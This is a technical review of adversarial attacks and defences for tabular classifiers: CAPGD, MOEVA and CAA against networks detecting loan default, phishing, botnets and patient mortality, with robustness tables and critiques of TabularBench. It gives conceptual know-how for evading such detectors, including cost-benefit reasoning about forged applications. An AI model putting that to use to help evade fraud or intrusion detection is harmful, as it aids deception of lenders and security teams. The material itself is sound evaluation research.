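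Choosing the weights is difficult. Simonetto and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Erdemir and colleagues that adds non-uniform changes to PGD. It limits the direction and size of the changes with a matrix built from correlations, masks and Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's prediction. Simonetto and colleagues consider the resulting rows more restricted but not fully feasible, because the method doesn't handle complex rules between features.

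Other attacks choose the weights differently. In their 2025 review, Dyrmishi and colleagues describe LowProFool as penalising changes to the features that correlate most with the outcome. A 2020 attack on intrusion detectors by Teuffenbach and colleagues weights each feature by how hard it is to modify. The two methods can weight the same feature differently. Income strongly predicts default, so LowProFool would penalise changes to it heavily, but an applicant may find it easy to overstate if nobody checks it.

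If the distance weights come from each network's own Shapley values, the set of allowed changes differs between networks, and their robust accuracies are no longer comparable. A benchmark would have to use the same weights for all networks.

### Costs and gains

A budget can also be an amount of money or time. If $c(x, x')$ is the cost of turning row $x$ into $x'$, the attack has to satisfy

$$c(x, x') \le B$$

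for some limit $B$. If the attacker gains $g(x')$ from a successful row, they have a reason to attack only when

$$g(x') - c(x, x') > 0.$$

In 2022, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso proposed considering both the cost and the benefit of a change. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe this method as a graph search like BF*, in which each link carries the real-world cost of the change, so the search looks for the lowest-cost path that flips the model's decision.

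Suppose a loan is worth $1,500 to an applicant, closing two credit accounts costs them $50 of effort, and forging proof of income costs $2,000. Closing the accounts is then worthwhile, but forging the income isn't, however short the distance income has to move. This formulation needs no special treatment for categories, because changing a category also has a dollar cost.

The difficulty of a change can also depend on its direction, but every norm above treats an increase and a decrease as equal. It is harder to obtain a larger income than to report a smaller one. The limit can vary between rows too, since someone who applies for 40,000 dollars has more to gain than someone who applies for 2,000.

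A budget based on the price of changing each feature requires someone to estimate those prices, and the estimates may be wrong or out of date. Two researchers with different estimates would get different robust accuracies for the same network. A shared L2 budget avoids that disagreement, but the scaling of the columns still determines how much of the budget each change uses, even though no one chose those weights.

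### What a reviewer would notice

Image research uses distance limits as a proxy for changes that a person would not notice. In tables, a human reviewer may check suspicious rows by hand, and Simonetto and colleagues cite work with a major bank to argue that attacks there should also be hard to notice. But a reviewer checks whether the values in a row fit together, while a norm combines the sizes of the changes in each column. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant who reports a slightly higher income. The change may not affect their risk category, but it can still prompt suspicion if the income no longer fits their employment status or declared expenses.

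One attempt to measure this is a 2021 study of fraud detection by Cartella and colleagues. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, it adapts three image attacks and uses norms that reflect how likely a person is to inspect each change. The inspection probabilities act as the weights above, but come from the reviewing process instead of the training data. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues noted that nobody had tested such measures against human judgement or compared them with one another, and chose L2 as the most established option.

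## What a high robust accuracy under these attacks shows

A successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable on that row, because one valid adversarial example settles the question. A failed attack proves much less, since a valid example may exist that the search did not reach. Let $r$ be the share of critical-class rows that the network classifies correctly and that no valid change within the budget can flip. Let $m_A$ be the share that some valid change would flip, but for which attack $A$ finds no such change. The measured robust accuracy is

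$$\hat r_A = r + m_A.$$

An experiment measures only the sum $r + m_A$, so robust accuracy is an upper bound on $r$. A stronger attack reduces $m_A$ and leaves $r$ unchanged. A lower bound on $r$ would require a proof that no valid row within the budget fools the network, and attacks do not provide such a proof.

Robust accuracy is also measured only on the critical class, so a network can score well by putting nearly every row in that class. In Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy's *TabularBench* (2024), an adversarially trained TabNet has 91.8% robust accuracy on the phishing data. It correctly classifies 99.4% of phishing addresses, but its accuracy over both classes is 70.0%. Because the classes are equal in size, this means it correctly classifies only about 41% of legitimate addresses. One VIME network, also trained on synthetic rows, reaches 100% robust accuracy on CTU-13 because it labels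 all traffic as botnet traffic. Simonetto and colleagues leave such collapsed models out of their main comparison of defences.

### Longer searches

The main CAA results come from ten CAPGD iterations and 100 MOEVA generations. Simonetto and colleagues also varied these two settings, one at a time, with the L2 budget at 0.5. Robust accuracy under CAA changed with the number of MOEVA generations as follows:

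| Dataset | Network | 50 (%) | 100 (%) | 200 (%) | 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | RLN | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| CTU-13 | VIME | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| CTU-13 | TabNet | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CTU-13 | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| CTU-13 | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| URL | TabTransformer | 9.3 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| URL | RLN | 11.3 | 10.8 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
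| URL | VIME | 53.8 | 49.5 | 34.7 | 28.5 |
| URL | STG | 64.5 | 58.0 | 48.2 | 43.7 |
| URL | TabNet | 14.0 | 11.0 | 5.9 | 0.3 |

RLN's 94.0% robust accuracy on CTU-13 was almost entirely $m_A$, since a search ten times as long found a valid adversarial example for practically every row. The 2024 experiments ran MOEVA for 100 generations on every dataset. Simonetto and colleagues describe their settings as the ones the original papers recommend, but in 2021 the group had used 1,000 generations on the botnet data. MOEVA took 98 seconds against RLN at 100 generations, so 1,000 would take about 16 minutes if the time grows in proportion.

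The RLN results also show that a search may not have finished even when running it longer barely lowers accuracy. Doubling the generations from 50 to 100 lowered RLN's accuracy by 1.8 points, but doubling them again to 200 lowered it by a further 69.9. Perhaps the botnet rows are so similar that the search needs about the same number of generations for most of them.

Raising the number of MOEVA generations from 100 to 1,000 lowers robust accuracy in 13 of the 20 combinations of dataset and network in Simonetto and colleagues' results, although they report a reduction in only four. Their four omit TabNet on URL, where robust accuracy falls from 11.0% to 0.3%. All five networks on WiDS lose between 1.6 and 4.7 points. The extra generations do not strengthen the attack on LCLD, where TabTransformer's robust accuracy rises from 7.9% to 10.5%, probably because MOEVA can discard successful rows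 during selection. If the attack stored every valid misclassified row it visited, a longer run could not do worse than a shorter one with the same random seed.

More CAPGD iterations help much less. The largest gain between 10 and 100 iterations is for TabNet on WiDS, where robust accuracy falls from 5.3% to 1.6%. That is only 3.7 points, but about 70% of the rows that had survived. Most of the gains come early. TabTransformer's robust accuracy on WiDS is 45.9% at 10 iterations, 42.8% at 20 and 42.4% at 100. On CTU-13, robust accuracy doesn't change for any model. Nobody seems to have raised both settings together, which would give a tighter bound than either sweep.

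These results cast doubt on other claims that rest on attacks run for 100 generations. In *TabularBench*, five malware-detection networks keep between 93% and 97% robust accuracy without any defence, and Simonetto and colleagues call them completely robust. But each row has 24,222 features, far more than in CTU-13, so 100 generations may be too few. Too short a search can also distort comparisons of defences. Adversarial training appears to improve RLN on CTU-13 by only three points, from 94.0% to 97.1%, but the undefended network's accuracy drops to zero under a longer search, and the adversarially trained network's may or may not.

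### Why CAPGD never succeeds on CTU-13

CAPGD fails on every CTU-13 row, while MOEVA, a search that uses no gradients, eventually breaks three of the five networks. In image research, this pattern is a standard warning sign of gradient masking, because a white-box attack has more information and should do better. Masking can occur when the network's output is flat or jagged around the input. Tabular data allows another explanation, because a gradient attack can find changes that fool the network but violate the data's constraints.

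The rules are the main cause of CAPGD's complete failure against VIME and TabNet under all 360 rules. When only the packet-size limits applied, CAPGD fooled VIME on every row and TabNet on most. The networks and the loss function were the same as before, so neither flat gradients nor a non-smooth architecture can explain the complete failure. CAPGD fooled RLN on far fewer rows in the same test, so something besides the rules may also be hindering the attack there. None of the three models is actually robust, because MOEVA found adversarial examples for all of them.

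TabTransformer's robustness is harder to judge. CAPGD lowered its accuracy by one point when only the packet-size limits applied, and 1,000 generations of MOEVA lowered it by 0.2 points. But CAA lowered it to 86.5% at a distance of 5, so the model's output responds to changes an attacker can make. TabTransformer may be robust at a distance of 0.5, or MOEVA may need more generations before accuracy falls, as it did with RLN, whose accuracy stayed flat for the first 100.

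STG's robust accuracy stayed high when Simonetto and colleagues raised the budget, lengthened either search or removed groups of constraints. One possible explanation is that the cross-entropy loss saturates, the problem that led Croce and Hein to replace it. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $g$ the gap between the two class scores, the gradient shrinks with $1-p = 1/(1+e^{g})$, which is 0.000045 at $g = 10$. If CAPGD multiplies its step size by the raw gradient, as in the 2024 equations, its steps become tiny. Scaling the gradient to length one would fix that, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds $p$ to exactly 1 once $g$ exceeds about 17, and the gradient can then become exactly zero.

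MOEVA's failure against STG could be due to saturation rather than robustness. MOEVA ranks candidates by $p$, so if $p$ is 1 for all of them, they tie on misclassification and the search only favours small, valid changes.

In *TabularBench*, STG and TabTransformer have identical precision (98.2%) and recall (95.3%) on clean CTU-13 data, despite their different architectures. The published recalls are consistent with a test set of 408 botnet rows, in which case both networks detect 389 of them and raise seven false alarms. They probably classify the same rows in the same way, using a pattern that cleanly separates most botnet traffic. STG's robustness is real under this threat model if that pattern lies in the 324 of 756 features that an attacker cannot change. If it lies in the changeable features, STG's predictions may be too confident for either attack to make progress.

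STG uses gates to select its features, so a quick check would be to see whether every open gate belongs to an unchangeable feature. If so, no attack within the constraints can work. One retrained version seems not to quite meet this condition. After STG was trained with additional synthetic rows, CAA fooled it on about one botnet row in 390.

### Checks from image research

The ensemble that Croce and Hein recommend for images runs Auto-PGD with two different losses, another type of gradient attack and a gradient-free search. CAA has one gradient attack with one loss, followed by one gradient-free search. Several checks could separate the explanations for CTU-13:

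| Check | What it would reveal | Status on tabular networks |
|---|---|---|
| Use the gap between class scores as the loss | Saturation | No published run with CAPGD or MOEVA appears to exist |
| Add random starts | A search stuck near one starting point | CAPGD has one by default; five seeds found no success on CTU-13 |
| Attack without gradients | Hidden gradients | MOEVA breaks three of five networks on CTU-13 |
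| Switch off the rules and count every misclassified row | Whether the rules are the obstacle | Done on CTU-13 only with parts of the rule set |
| Reuse rows that fooled another network | Hidden gradients and saturation | Done in 2025 on three datasets, without CTU-13 |
| Allow any distance | Whether changeable features can flip the prediction | CAA stopped at a budget of 5 |

*TabularBench* includes attacks that ignore the relations between features, but its scores don't measure robustness without those relations, because Simonetto and colleagues count invalid rows as failed attacks. On CTU-13, these attacks therefore leave all five undefended networks at their original accuracy. The same scoring makes TabTransformer look strong on URL, where its robust accuracy is 82.5% under an attack that ignores the relations and 8.9% under CAA.

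An attack that needs only the predicted class would avoid the saturation problem, because the class still changes at the boundary however confident the network is on either side. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) introduces such an attack for tabular data. It uses Shapley values to find the features that matter most to the model, and its success rates are often above 95% against classical models, ensembles and transformers. Settling the question for STG would require running this attack on CTU-13 with all 360 rules enforced.

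The transfer check has produced the clearest evidence that CAA misses valid examples. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues attacked nine models with CAA, then gave the changed rows from each model to the others without further optimisation. The models included TabICL, a pretrained transformer that classifies a row by comparing it with a sample of labelled rows. A direct attack has access to its target, so it should beat rows made for a different model:

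| Target | Dataset | Robust accuracy under direct CAA (%) | Under the best transferred rows (%) | Source of those rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | LCLD | 27.5 | 6.5 | VIME |
| TabICL | URL | 20.2 | 17.5 | RLN |
| TabICL | LCLD | 10.2 | 8.8 | VIME |
| STG | URL | 56.9 | 81.3 | VIME |
| STG | LCLD | 52.6 | 59.8 | TabTransformer |

For the random forest, the direct attack missed valid examples for at least 21% of critical-class rows. CAPGD can't attack a forest, so the direct result comes from MOEVA alone. A forest's output probability changes in jumps, which may leave MOEVA with nothing to guide its search for many generations, so a gradient-free search is also an imperfect control. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude in their review that it is still unclear what makes gradient-free attacks work under realistic constraints.

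TabICL shows more specific signs of unhelpful gradients. On URL, CAPGD alone left it with 82.9% robust accuracy, while the rows that CAA had built against RLN brought it down to 17.5%. Transferring rows also takes little compute, since after the attack on RLN (19 seconds on URL in the 2024 experiments) each new target needs only one prediction per row. Counting a row as broken when either method succeeds would bound robust accuracy at least as tightly as either method alone. Against STG, the direct attack is much stronger than transfer, so this check gives no sign of hidden gradients on URL or LCLD. The check can't be applied to CTU-13, because the study excluded that dataset for having more than the 500 features its pretrained models accept.

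### The "parameter-free" claim

Simonetto and colleagues call CAPGD parameter-free apart from the number of iterations. That is fair as far as step sizes go, since CAPGD adjusts them automatically. Extra iterations have little effect, which also supports a default of 10 or 20.

CAPGD copies its constants for momentum, step halving and checkpoints from Auto-PGD. The ablation includes no other values, so it doesn't show whether these constants, chosen for images, also work well for tables. The user still has to choose the budget, the norm, the scaling of the columns and the number of starts.

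How the constraints are written can matter more than any of these settings, as it did for VIME on CTU-13. A network looks more robust than it is if a constraint is stricter than reality, and less robust if a constraint is missing. Two people who write constraints for the same table will probably get different robust accuracies, even with the same parameter-free attack.

The second half of CAA is MOEVA with a fixed population size, mutation rate and number of generations, although Simonetto and colleagues criticise MOEVA because users have to tune these settings. No single default suits every case, since RLN on CTU-13 needs more generations and TabTransformer on LCLD needs a larger population. Anyone who reports a high robust accuracy should therefore show how it changes as the population size and number of generations increase.

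### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The study of pretrained models is the most extensive later test of CAPGD and CAA, but it is not independent, since Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy co-wrote it. It repeats the 2024 attacks on the same five architectures. For all 15 combinations of network and dataset it covers, robust accuracy under CAA is within 2.4 points of the earlier figure. The results are therefore reproducible within the group, but both studies would overestimate robust accuracy if the attack missed the same vulnerable rows each time.

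The sweeps in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* resemble the 2024 ones. Raising CAPGD's iterations from 5 to 20 barely changed the robust accuracy of TabICL and TabPFNv2 (another pretrained transformer) in most cases. Raising MOEVA's generations from 50 to 200 more than halved it on URL for both models and also lowered it on WiDS. The main results again use 100 generations, so they probably overstate the two models' robustness.

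Other groups have mostly used different attacks. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared CaFA with PGD, CPGD, MOEVA and two attacks by Sheatsley and colleagues, but not with CAPGD or CAA. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* uses CaFA for its tabular experiments. Djilani and colleagues, from the Luxembourg group, left out CaFA because its constraint-mining program cannot handle too many constraints, which they say is a problem for their datasets. That reason does not seem to fit URL, which has only 14 written relations, unless mining would add many more.

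AURORA, Silva and colleagues' evaluation tool, includes five attacks, and only Carlini–Wagner uses gradients. Its worst-case score is based on the most effective attack for each goal, whereas CAA counts a row as broken if either of its two attacks succeeds. The difference is 6.5 points for TabNet on URL.

*TabAttackBench* (2025) ranks attacks by success rate and by how noticeable their changes are, using measures such as the number of altered features. A high rank would not show how many valid examples an attack misses. To estimate that, an outside group would have to run several strong attacks on the same networks, with the same constraints and budget, and count the rows that only one attack breaks.

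## How tabular network architectures compare under attack

On the same dataset, CAA can reduce one network to 0% robust accuracy and leave another above 50%. The five networks that Simonetto and colleagues attacked in 2024 process a row in different ways, and some of these differences could help or hinder an attacker. The last column of the table lists possible effects, which the 2024 experiments did not test.

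| Network | How it processes a row | Possible effect on an attack |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | Attention layers turn each category into numbers that depend on the row's other categories | Its developers claim that it copes better with noisy inputs, but an L2 budget of 0.5 probably rules out category changes anyway |
| TabNet | Several sub-networks run in sequence, and attention picks features for each of them, row by row | Changing one feature can also change which features the network uses |
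| RLN (regularization learning network) | Training learns a separate penalty for each weight and leaves very few weights active | Lower sensitivity should help, but relying on few inputs could hurt |
| STG (stochastic gates) | Training opens or closes a gate for each feature, and the gates are the same for all rows | Changes to features behind closed gates have no effect |
| VIME | An encoder first learns to fill in masked values, and a classifier then builds on it | The encoder may react strongly to rows whose columns don't fit together |

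The next table gives each network's accuracy on the critical class after standard training, before the attack and under CAA with a budget of 0.5.

| Dataset | TabTransformer (%) | RLN (%) | VIME (%) | STG (%) | TabNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 93.6 → 8.9 | 94.4 → 10.8 | 92.5 → 49.5 | 93.3 → 58.0 | 93.4 → 11.0 |
| LCLD | 69.5 → 7.9 | 68.3 → 0.0 | 67.0 → 2.4 | 66.4 → 53.6 | 67.4 → 0.4 |
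| CTU-13 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 97.8 → 94.0 | 95.1 → 40.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 96.1 → 0.0 |
| WiDS | 75.5 → 45.9 | 77.5 → 60.9 | 72.3 → 50.3 | 77.6 → 63.8 | 79.7 → 5.3 |

On URL, the five networks differ in accuracy by at most 1.9 points before the attack and by up to 49.1 points under attack. On WiDS, TabNet has the highest accuracy before the attack and the lowest afterwards.

Other measures of clean performance don't predict robustness either. *TabularBench* reports each network's AUC, the probability that the network gives a random critical-class row a higher risk score than a random row of the other class. On LCLD, TabNet has the highest AUC of the five (0.722) and STG the lowest (0.709). A lender who chose by AUC would pick TabNet, which has 0.4% robust accuracy, over STG, which has 53.6%.

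STG ranks first on three datasets and ties with TabTransformer on CTU-13. The ranking of the other architectures varies by dataset. RLN is second on WiDS but last on LCLD, while TabTransformer is second on LCLD but last on URL. The CTU-13 ranking also depends on how long the search runs, since RLN's robust accuracy falls from 94.0% to zero when MOEVA runs for 1,000 generations. One table in *TabularBench* gives STG 50.3% on WiDS, which would put it behind RLN, but this is probably a copying error because 50.3% is VIME's figure and the benchmark's detailed results give STG 63.8%.

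### What might explain the differences

Each cell in the table above describes a single trained network. The five random seeds used for each figure vary only the attack, so a difference between two cells could come from the architecture, the hyperparameters or chance in training.

*TabularBench* offers a partial check, because Simonetto and colleagues retrained each network six times, adding a different kind of synthetic row to the real data each time. On LCLD, the retrained versions of RLN have between 0.0% and 0.5% robust accuracy, VIME's have between 0.5% and 2.0%, and TabTransformer's between 4.8% and 10.1%. STG's range from 22.2% to 59.5%, so it keeps its advantage on the credit data after retraining. On URL, however, retraining raises TabNet from 11.0% to between 87.8% and 95.2%, so its rank there evidently depends on more than its architecture.

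STG's gates are the most natural explanation for its lead. As with CTU-13, most of the open gates may belong to features that the attacker cannot change. On URL, however, STG must also use features that the attacker can change, because its robust accuracy falls to 16.1% at a budget of 1. Simonetto and colleagues do not report which gates are open.

The transfer experiments in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* are consistent with STG relying on fewer changeable features than the other networks. On LCLD, STG keeps 59.8% to 65.1% accuracy on rows that CAA altered to fool other models, compared with 66.0% on unchanged rows. When CAA attacks STG directly, it fools STG on about 13 of every 100 critical-class loans, and the same altered rows lower the accuracy of the other four networks by 8.6 to 10.8 points. Most changes that fool STG therefore fool the others too, and the others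 have weaknesses that STG lacks. But a network that was less sensitive to every feature could produce the same pattern.

RLN was designed for lower sensitivity, but it has the lowest robust accuracy on LCLD. Its sparse weights may make its decisions depend on a few features that an attacker can change, but the published experiments don't isolate this effect.

### Adversarial training with ordinary PGD

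Adversarial training attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct class of the changed rows. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, it looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} l(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \Big].$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum. Simonetto and colleagues used ordinary PGD, which ignores the relations between features, so the networks train largely on impossible rows. This can still help because the valid rows are a subset of the rows in the ball:

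$$\max_{\substack{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon \\ x+\delta \in \mathcal{X}_\Omega}} l(h_\theta(x+\delta), y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} l(h_\theta(x+\delta), y).$$

A network that classifies every row in the ball correctly also classifies the valid ones correctly, but it may lose accuracy by resisting rows that could never occur.

The next table shows the networks after adversarial training. The column for the other class (legitimate addresses, repaid loans, normal traffic and surviving patients) is calculated from the overall accuracy, recall and class shares published in *TabularBench*.

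| Dataset | Network | Critical class, no attack (%) | Other class, no attack (%) | Critical class, CAA (%) | Change under CAA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.9 | 92 | 56.7 | +47.8 |
| URL | RLN | 95.2 | 91 | 56.2 | +45.4 |
| URL | VIME | 93.4 | 92 | 69.8 | +20.3 |
| URL | STG | 94.3 | 78 | 90.0 | +32.0 |
| URL | TabNet | 99.5 | 41 | 91.8 | +80.8 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 73.9 | 55 | 70.3 | +62.4 |
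| LCLD | RLN | 69.5 | 61 | 63.0 | +63.0 |
| LCLD | VIME | 65.5 | 65 | 10.4 | +8.0 |
| LCLD | STG | 15.6 | 94 | 12.1 | −41.5 |
| LCLD | TabNet | 0.0 | 100 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| CTU-13 | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 100 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| CTU-13 | RLN | 97.3 | 100 | 97.1 | +3.0 |
| CTU-13 | VIME | 95.1 | 100 | 94.0 | +53.2 |
| CTU-13 | STG | 95.1 | 100 | 95.1 | −0.2 |
| CTU-13 | TabNet | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
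| WiDS | TabTransformer | 77.3 | 80 | 65.1 | +19.2 |
| WiDS | RLN | 78.0 | 79 | 66.6 | +5.7 |
| WiDS | VIME | 72.1 | 83 | 52.1 | +1.8 |
| WiDS | STG | 62.6 | 90 | 45.2 | −18.6 |
| WiDS | TabNet | 98.4 | 2 | 58.4 | +53.1 |

Adversarial training succeeds most clearly with RLN on LCLD. It raises the model's robust accuracy from 0.0% to 63.0%, while the share of repaid loans that the model accepts falls only from 63% to 61%. TabTransformer gains almost as much robust accuracy, but its share of accepted repaid loans falls from 62% to 55%. VIME's robust accuracy rises to just 10.4%.

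STG shows why the other class matters. Adversarial training raises its robust accuracy on URL by 32 points, but the share of legitimate addresses it recognises falls from 91% to 78%. On LCLD, STG mostly stops predicting default after training and flags only 15.6% of the bad loans. About 78% of these stay flagged under attack, compared with 81% of those it flagged before training, so the training brought no gain even on the loans that STG still catches.

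### Networks that give almost everyone the same answer

Adversarially trained TabNet predicts the same class for almost every row on LCLD, CTU-13 and WiDS, though which class depends on the dataset. On LCLD it never predicts default, so its accuracy on defaulted loans is 0% with or without an attack, but its overall accuracy is still 79.9% because about four fifths of borrowers repaid. On CTU-13 it detects only 0.2% of the botnet rows, yet its overall accuracy is 99.3%. On WiDS it predicts death for almost every patient, which explains its 98.4% accuracy on patients who died and most of its 53-point gain under CAA.

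The *TabularBench* leaderboard sorts networks by robust accuracy under CAA, so this kind of over-prediction raises a network's rank. In a June 2024 screenshot, the first STG entry for CTU-13 has 98.3% robust accuracy but 43.6% overall accuracy, and only about one in 79 of its alarms is a real botnet.

After adversarial training, TabNet still usually ranks risky rows above safe ones, with an AUC of 0.978 on CTU-13 and 0.835 on WiDS. Its scores have probably shifted to one side of the decision threshold. Simonetto and colleagues chose hyperparameters by cross-validated AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so they could not have detected such a shift this way. Moving the threshold might make the network usable again, but someone would have to repeat the attack, because the threshold determines which rows count as misclassified. Comparing networks at the same false-alarm rate would avoid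 the problem.

### What synthetic training rows add

*TabularBench* extends the comparison to five datasets, adding malware detection, and to training sets with synthetic rows. Five of the six augmentation methods are generative models trained on the real data. WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN train a generator against a second network that is trained to recognise its output, TVAE compresses rows and reconstructs them, and GOGGLE learns a graph of dependencies between columns. The sixth, Cutmix, takes half the features from one row and half from another of the same class. Like MOEVA's crossover, this can combine one row's loan amount with another's instalment, so many Cutmix rows probably break the instalment formula.

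Each training batch contains equal numbers of real and synthetic rows. In adversarial training, the attack changes half of the real rows and half of the synthetic rows. Seven training sets (including the one without synthetic rows), two training methods and five architectures give up to 70 networks per dataset. The detailed results cover 270 networks on four datasets instead of 280, because CTU-13 has no GOGGLE version. Simonetto and colleagues did not test augmentation on the malware data, where they already considered every network robust.

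On LCLD, the choice of synthetic rows has a large effect on robust accuracy under CAA:

| Network | Standard training (%) | Adversarial (%) | Adversarial + CTGAN (%) | Adversarial + TVAE (%) | Adversarial + Cutmix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9 | 70.3 | 78.5 | 66.5 | 71.0 |
| RLN | 0.0 | 63.0 | 54.3 | 64.3 | 47.0 |
| VIME | 2.4 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 66.1 | 52.9 |
| STG | 53.6 | 12.1 | 81.2 | 67.8 | 36.2 |
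| TabNet | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Training with TVAE rows brings four of the five networks within 3.5 points of each other, compared with 53.6 points under standard training. These four accept between 60% and 62% of the repaid loans, so none of them gets its score by rejecting everyone. The large differences between these architectures on LCLD therefore came mostly from how well standard training suited each of them. VIME's 10.4%, for instance, can't reflect a limit of its architecture, since each of the six kinds of synthetic rows raises it to at least 52.9%. All of these figures use MOEVA's short search and could fall under a longer one.

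Training with CTGAN rows gives the highest robust accuracy in the table, partly because the networks over-predict default. STG trained this way reaches 81.2% robust accuracy but accepts only 42% of the repaid loans, compared with 61% when trained with TVAE rows.

A better network can also receive a slightly lower score. On URL, TabNet reaches 91.8% robust accuracy with adversarial training alone and 89.9% with CTGAN rows added. But the version with CTGAN rows recognises 80% of legitimate addresses, compared with 41% for the version without them, so most users would prefer it. It may also be more robust when the attacker can make larger changes. At a budget of 5, TabNet's robust accuracy on URL drops to 0% with adversarial training alone, while the best version with augmentation stays above 40%.

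Seven of the URL networks, six of them versions of TabNet, have between 89.1% and 90.0% robust accuracy. They may all depend on one yes/no feature that identifies about nine in ten phishing addresses, such as whether a search engine lists the site. Flipping that feature would change the input by a distance of 1, twice the attack's budget. This dependence would also explain a sharp fall in robust accuracy at a budget of 5. It is a guess, but comparing the networks' most important features would test it.

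Gains on WiDS are smaller. Synthetic rows from TVAE raise accuracy under attack from 66.6% to 71.1% for adversarially trained RLN and from 52.1% to 61.8% for VIME. Rows from CTGAN raise STG's accuracy from 45.2% to 73.8%, again with more false alarms.

Two of the benchmark's summary claims are hard to match with its detailed results. Simonetto and colleagues write that Cutmix is often the best augmentation, in 7 of 20 combinations of network and dataset, but in the detailed results for adversarial training it never has the highest robust accuracy outright. The count may use another criterion, such as one that includes clean accuracy. Simonetto and colleagues also report that adversarial training without augmentation wins in only four combinations, three of which involve TabNet, including the collapsed versions on LCLD and WiDS.

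Simonetto and colleagues compared WGAN's synthetic loans with TableGAN's to find out why some networks collapse. A detector could not tell the two apart, and statistical tests showed no pattern specific to WGAN. The cause more likely lies in TabNet's training. On LCLD, the other four architectures learned normally from WGAN's synthetic loans, and TabNet collapsed under adversarial training even without synthetic data.

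In the benchmark, clean and robust accuracy also become correlated after adversarial training. The correlation across networks rises from 0.15 to 0.76 on LCLD and from 0.03 to 0.79 on WiDS. Part of this increase follows from the definition of robust accuracy, which cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same class. A network that detects 0.2% of botnets without an attack can detect at most 0.2% under attack, and a few such networks can create a strong correlation by themselves. On CTU-13, where several TabNets score at or near 0% or 100%, the correlation is 1.

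### Pretrained models for tables

TabPFNv2 and TabICL don't train on the dataset at hand. Their developers pre-trained them on large numbers of synthetic tables, and the models compare each new row with a set of labelled rows called the context. In their 2025 experiments, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues limited the context to 10,000 rows, so the models used about 1% of the LCLD training data. They kept the budget of 0.5 and gave the attacker access to the weights and the context.

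The table compares the two models with the tree-based models XGBoost and random forest, and with the most and least robust of the five networks on each dataset. Each cell gives accuracy on the critical class before the attack and under CAA.

| Model | LCLD (%) | URL (%) | WiDS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
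| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG (most robust network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| Least robust network | RLN: 68.1 → 0.0 | TabTransformer: 93.6 → 8.3 | TabNet: 79.7 → 5.5 |

Both pretrained models are more robust than four of the five specialised networks on LCLD and three of them on URL. They do worse on WiDS, where only TabNet and the random forest have lower robust accuracy. The pretrained models are significantly more vulnerable than STG, but these results don't support Djilani and colleagues' conclusion that they are significantly more vulnerable than specialised models in general.

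The context gives a defender something to keep secret. Djilani and colleagues built attacks on a copy of the model with a different context and then tried the changed rows on the original:

| Dataset | Target | Copy has 10% of the context (%) | Copy has other rows from the same data (%) | Copy has the exact context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | TabPFNv2 | 46.0 | 32.6 | 9.2 |
| LCLD | TabICL | 43.4 | 27.9 | 10.1 |
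| URL | TabPFNv2 | 62.2 | – | 25.4 |
| URL | TabICL | 53.5 | – | 20.3 |
| WiDS | TabPFNv2 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 30.8 |
| WiDS | TabICL | 50.4 | 40.3 | 30.5 |

Hiding the context from the attacker roughly triples robust accuracy on LCLD when the attacker can draw an equally large sample from the same data, but it helps TabPFNv2 little on WiDS. According to the accompanying text, a fresh sample serves the attacker better than the exact context on LCLD, but the figures contradict this.

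Pretrained models can also help an attacker who doesn't have the target model but has some labelled rows, because they can serve as a stand-in without being trained. On WiDS, rows built against TabICL reduce XGBoost's accuracy from 80.4% to 56.7%, the largest drop caused by rows from any model in the study. Against the random forest, rows built against TabNet work better, reducing accuracy to 11.9%, compared with 27.7% for TabICL's.

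### Changing the context instead of the weights

Since these models learn a new task from their context, Djilani and colleagues defend them by putting attacked rows into it. Their method, adversarial in-context learning, works as follows:

1. Split the context into five parts.
2. Attack selected rows in one part while the model uses the other four as its context.
3. Replace those rows with their attacked versions and keep the correct labels.
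4. Repeat for the other parts, then reshuffle and start again, for up to 20 rounds.

Each attack starts from the original version of a row and stays within a distance of 0.3, so changes don't build up over the rounds. The model's weights never change. For comparison, Djilani and colleagues also fine-tuned the weights on attacked rows and left the context as it was. Robust accuracy under CAA was as follows:

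| Dataset | Model | No defence (%) | New context, CAA rows (%) | New context, CAPGD rows (%) | New weights, CAA rows (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | TabPFNv2 | 9.0 | 41.2 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| LCLD | TabICL | 10.2 | 39.6 | 20.8 | 20.4 |
| URL | TabPFNv2 | 25.2 | 69.4 | 25.9 | 31.2 |
| URL | TabICL | 20.2 | 75.6 | 31.0 | 22.6 |
| WiDS | TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 51.5 | 42.5 | 31.1 |
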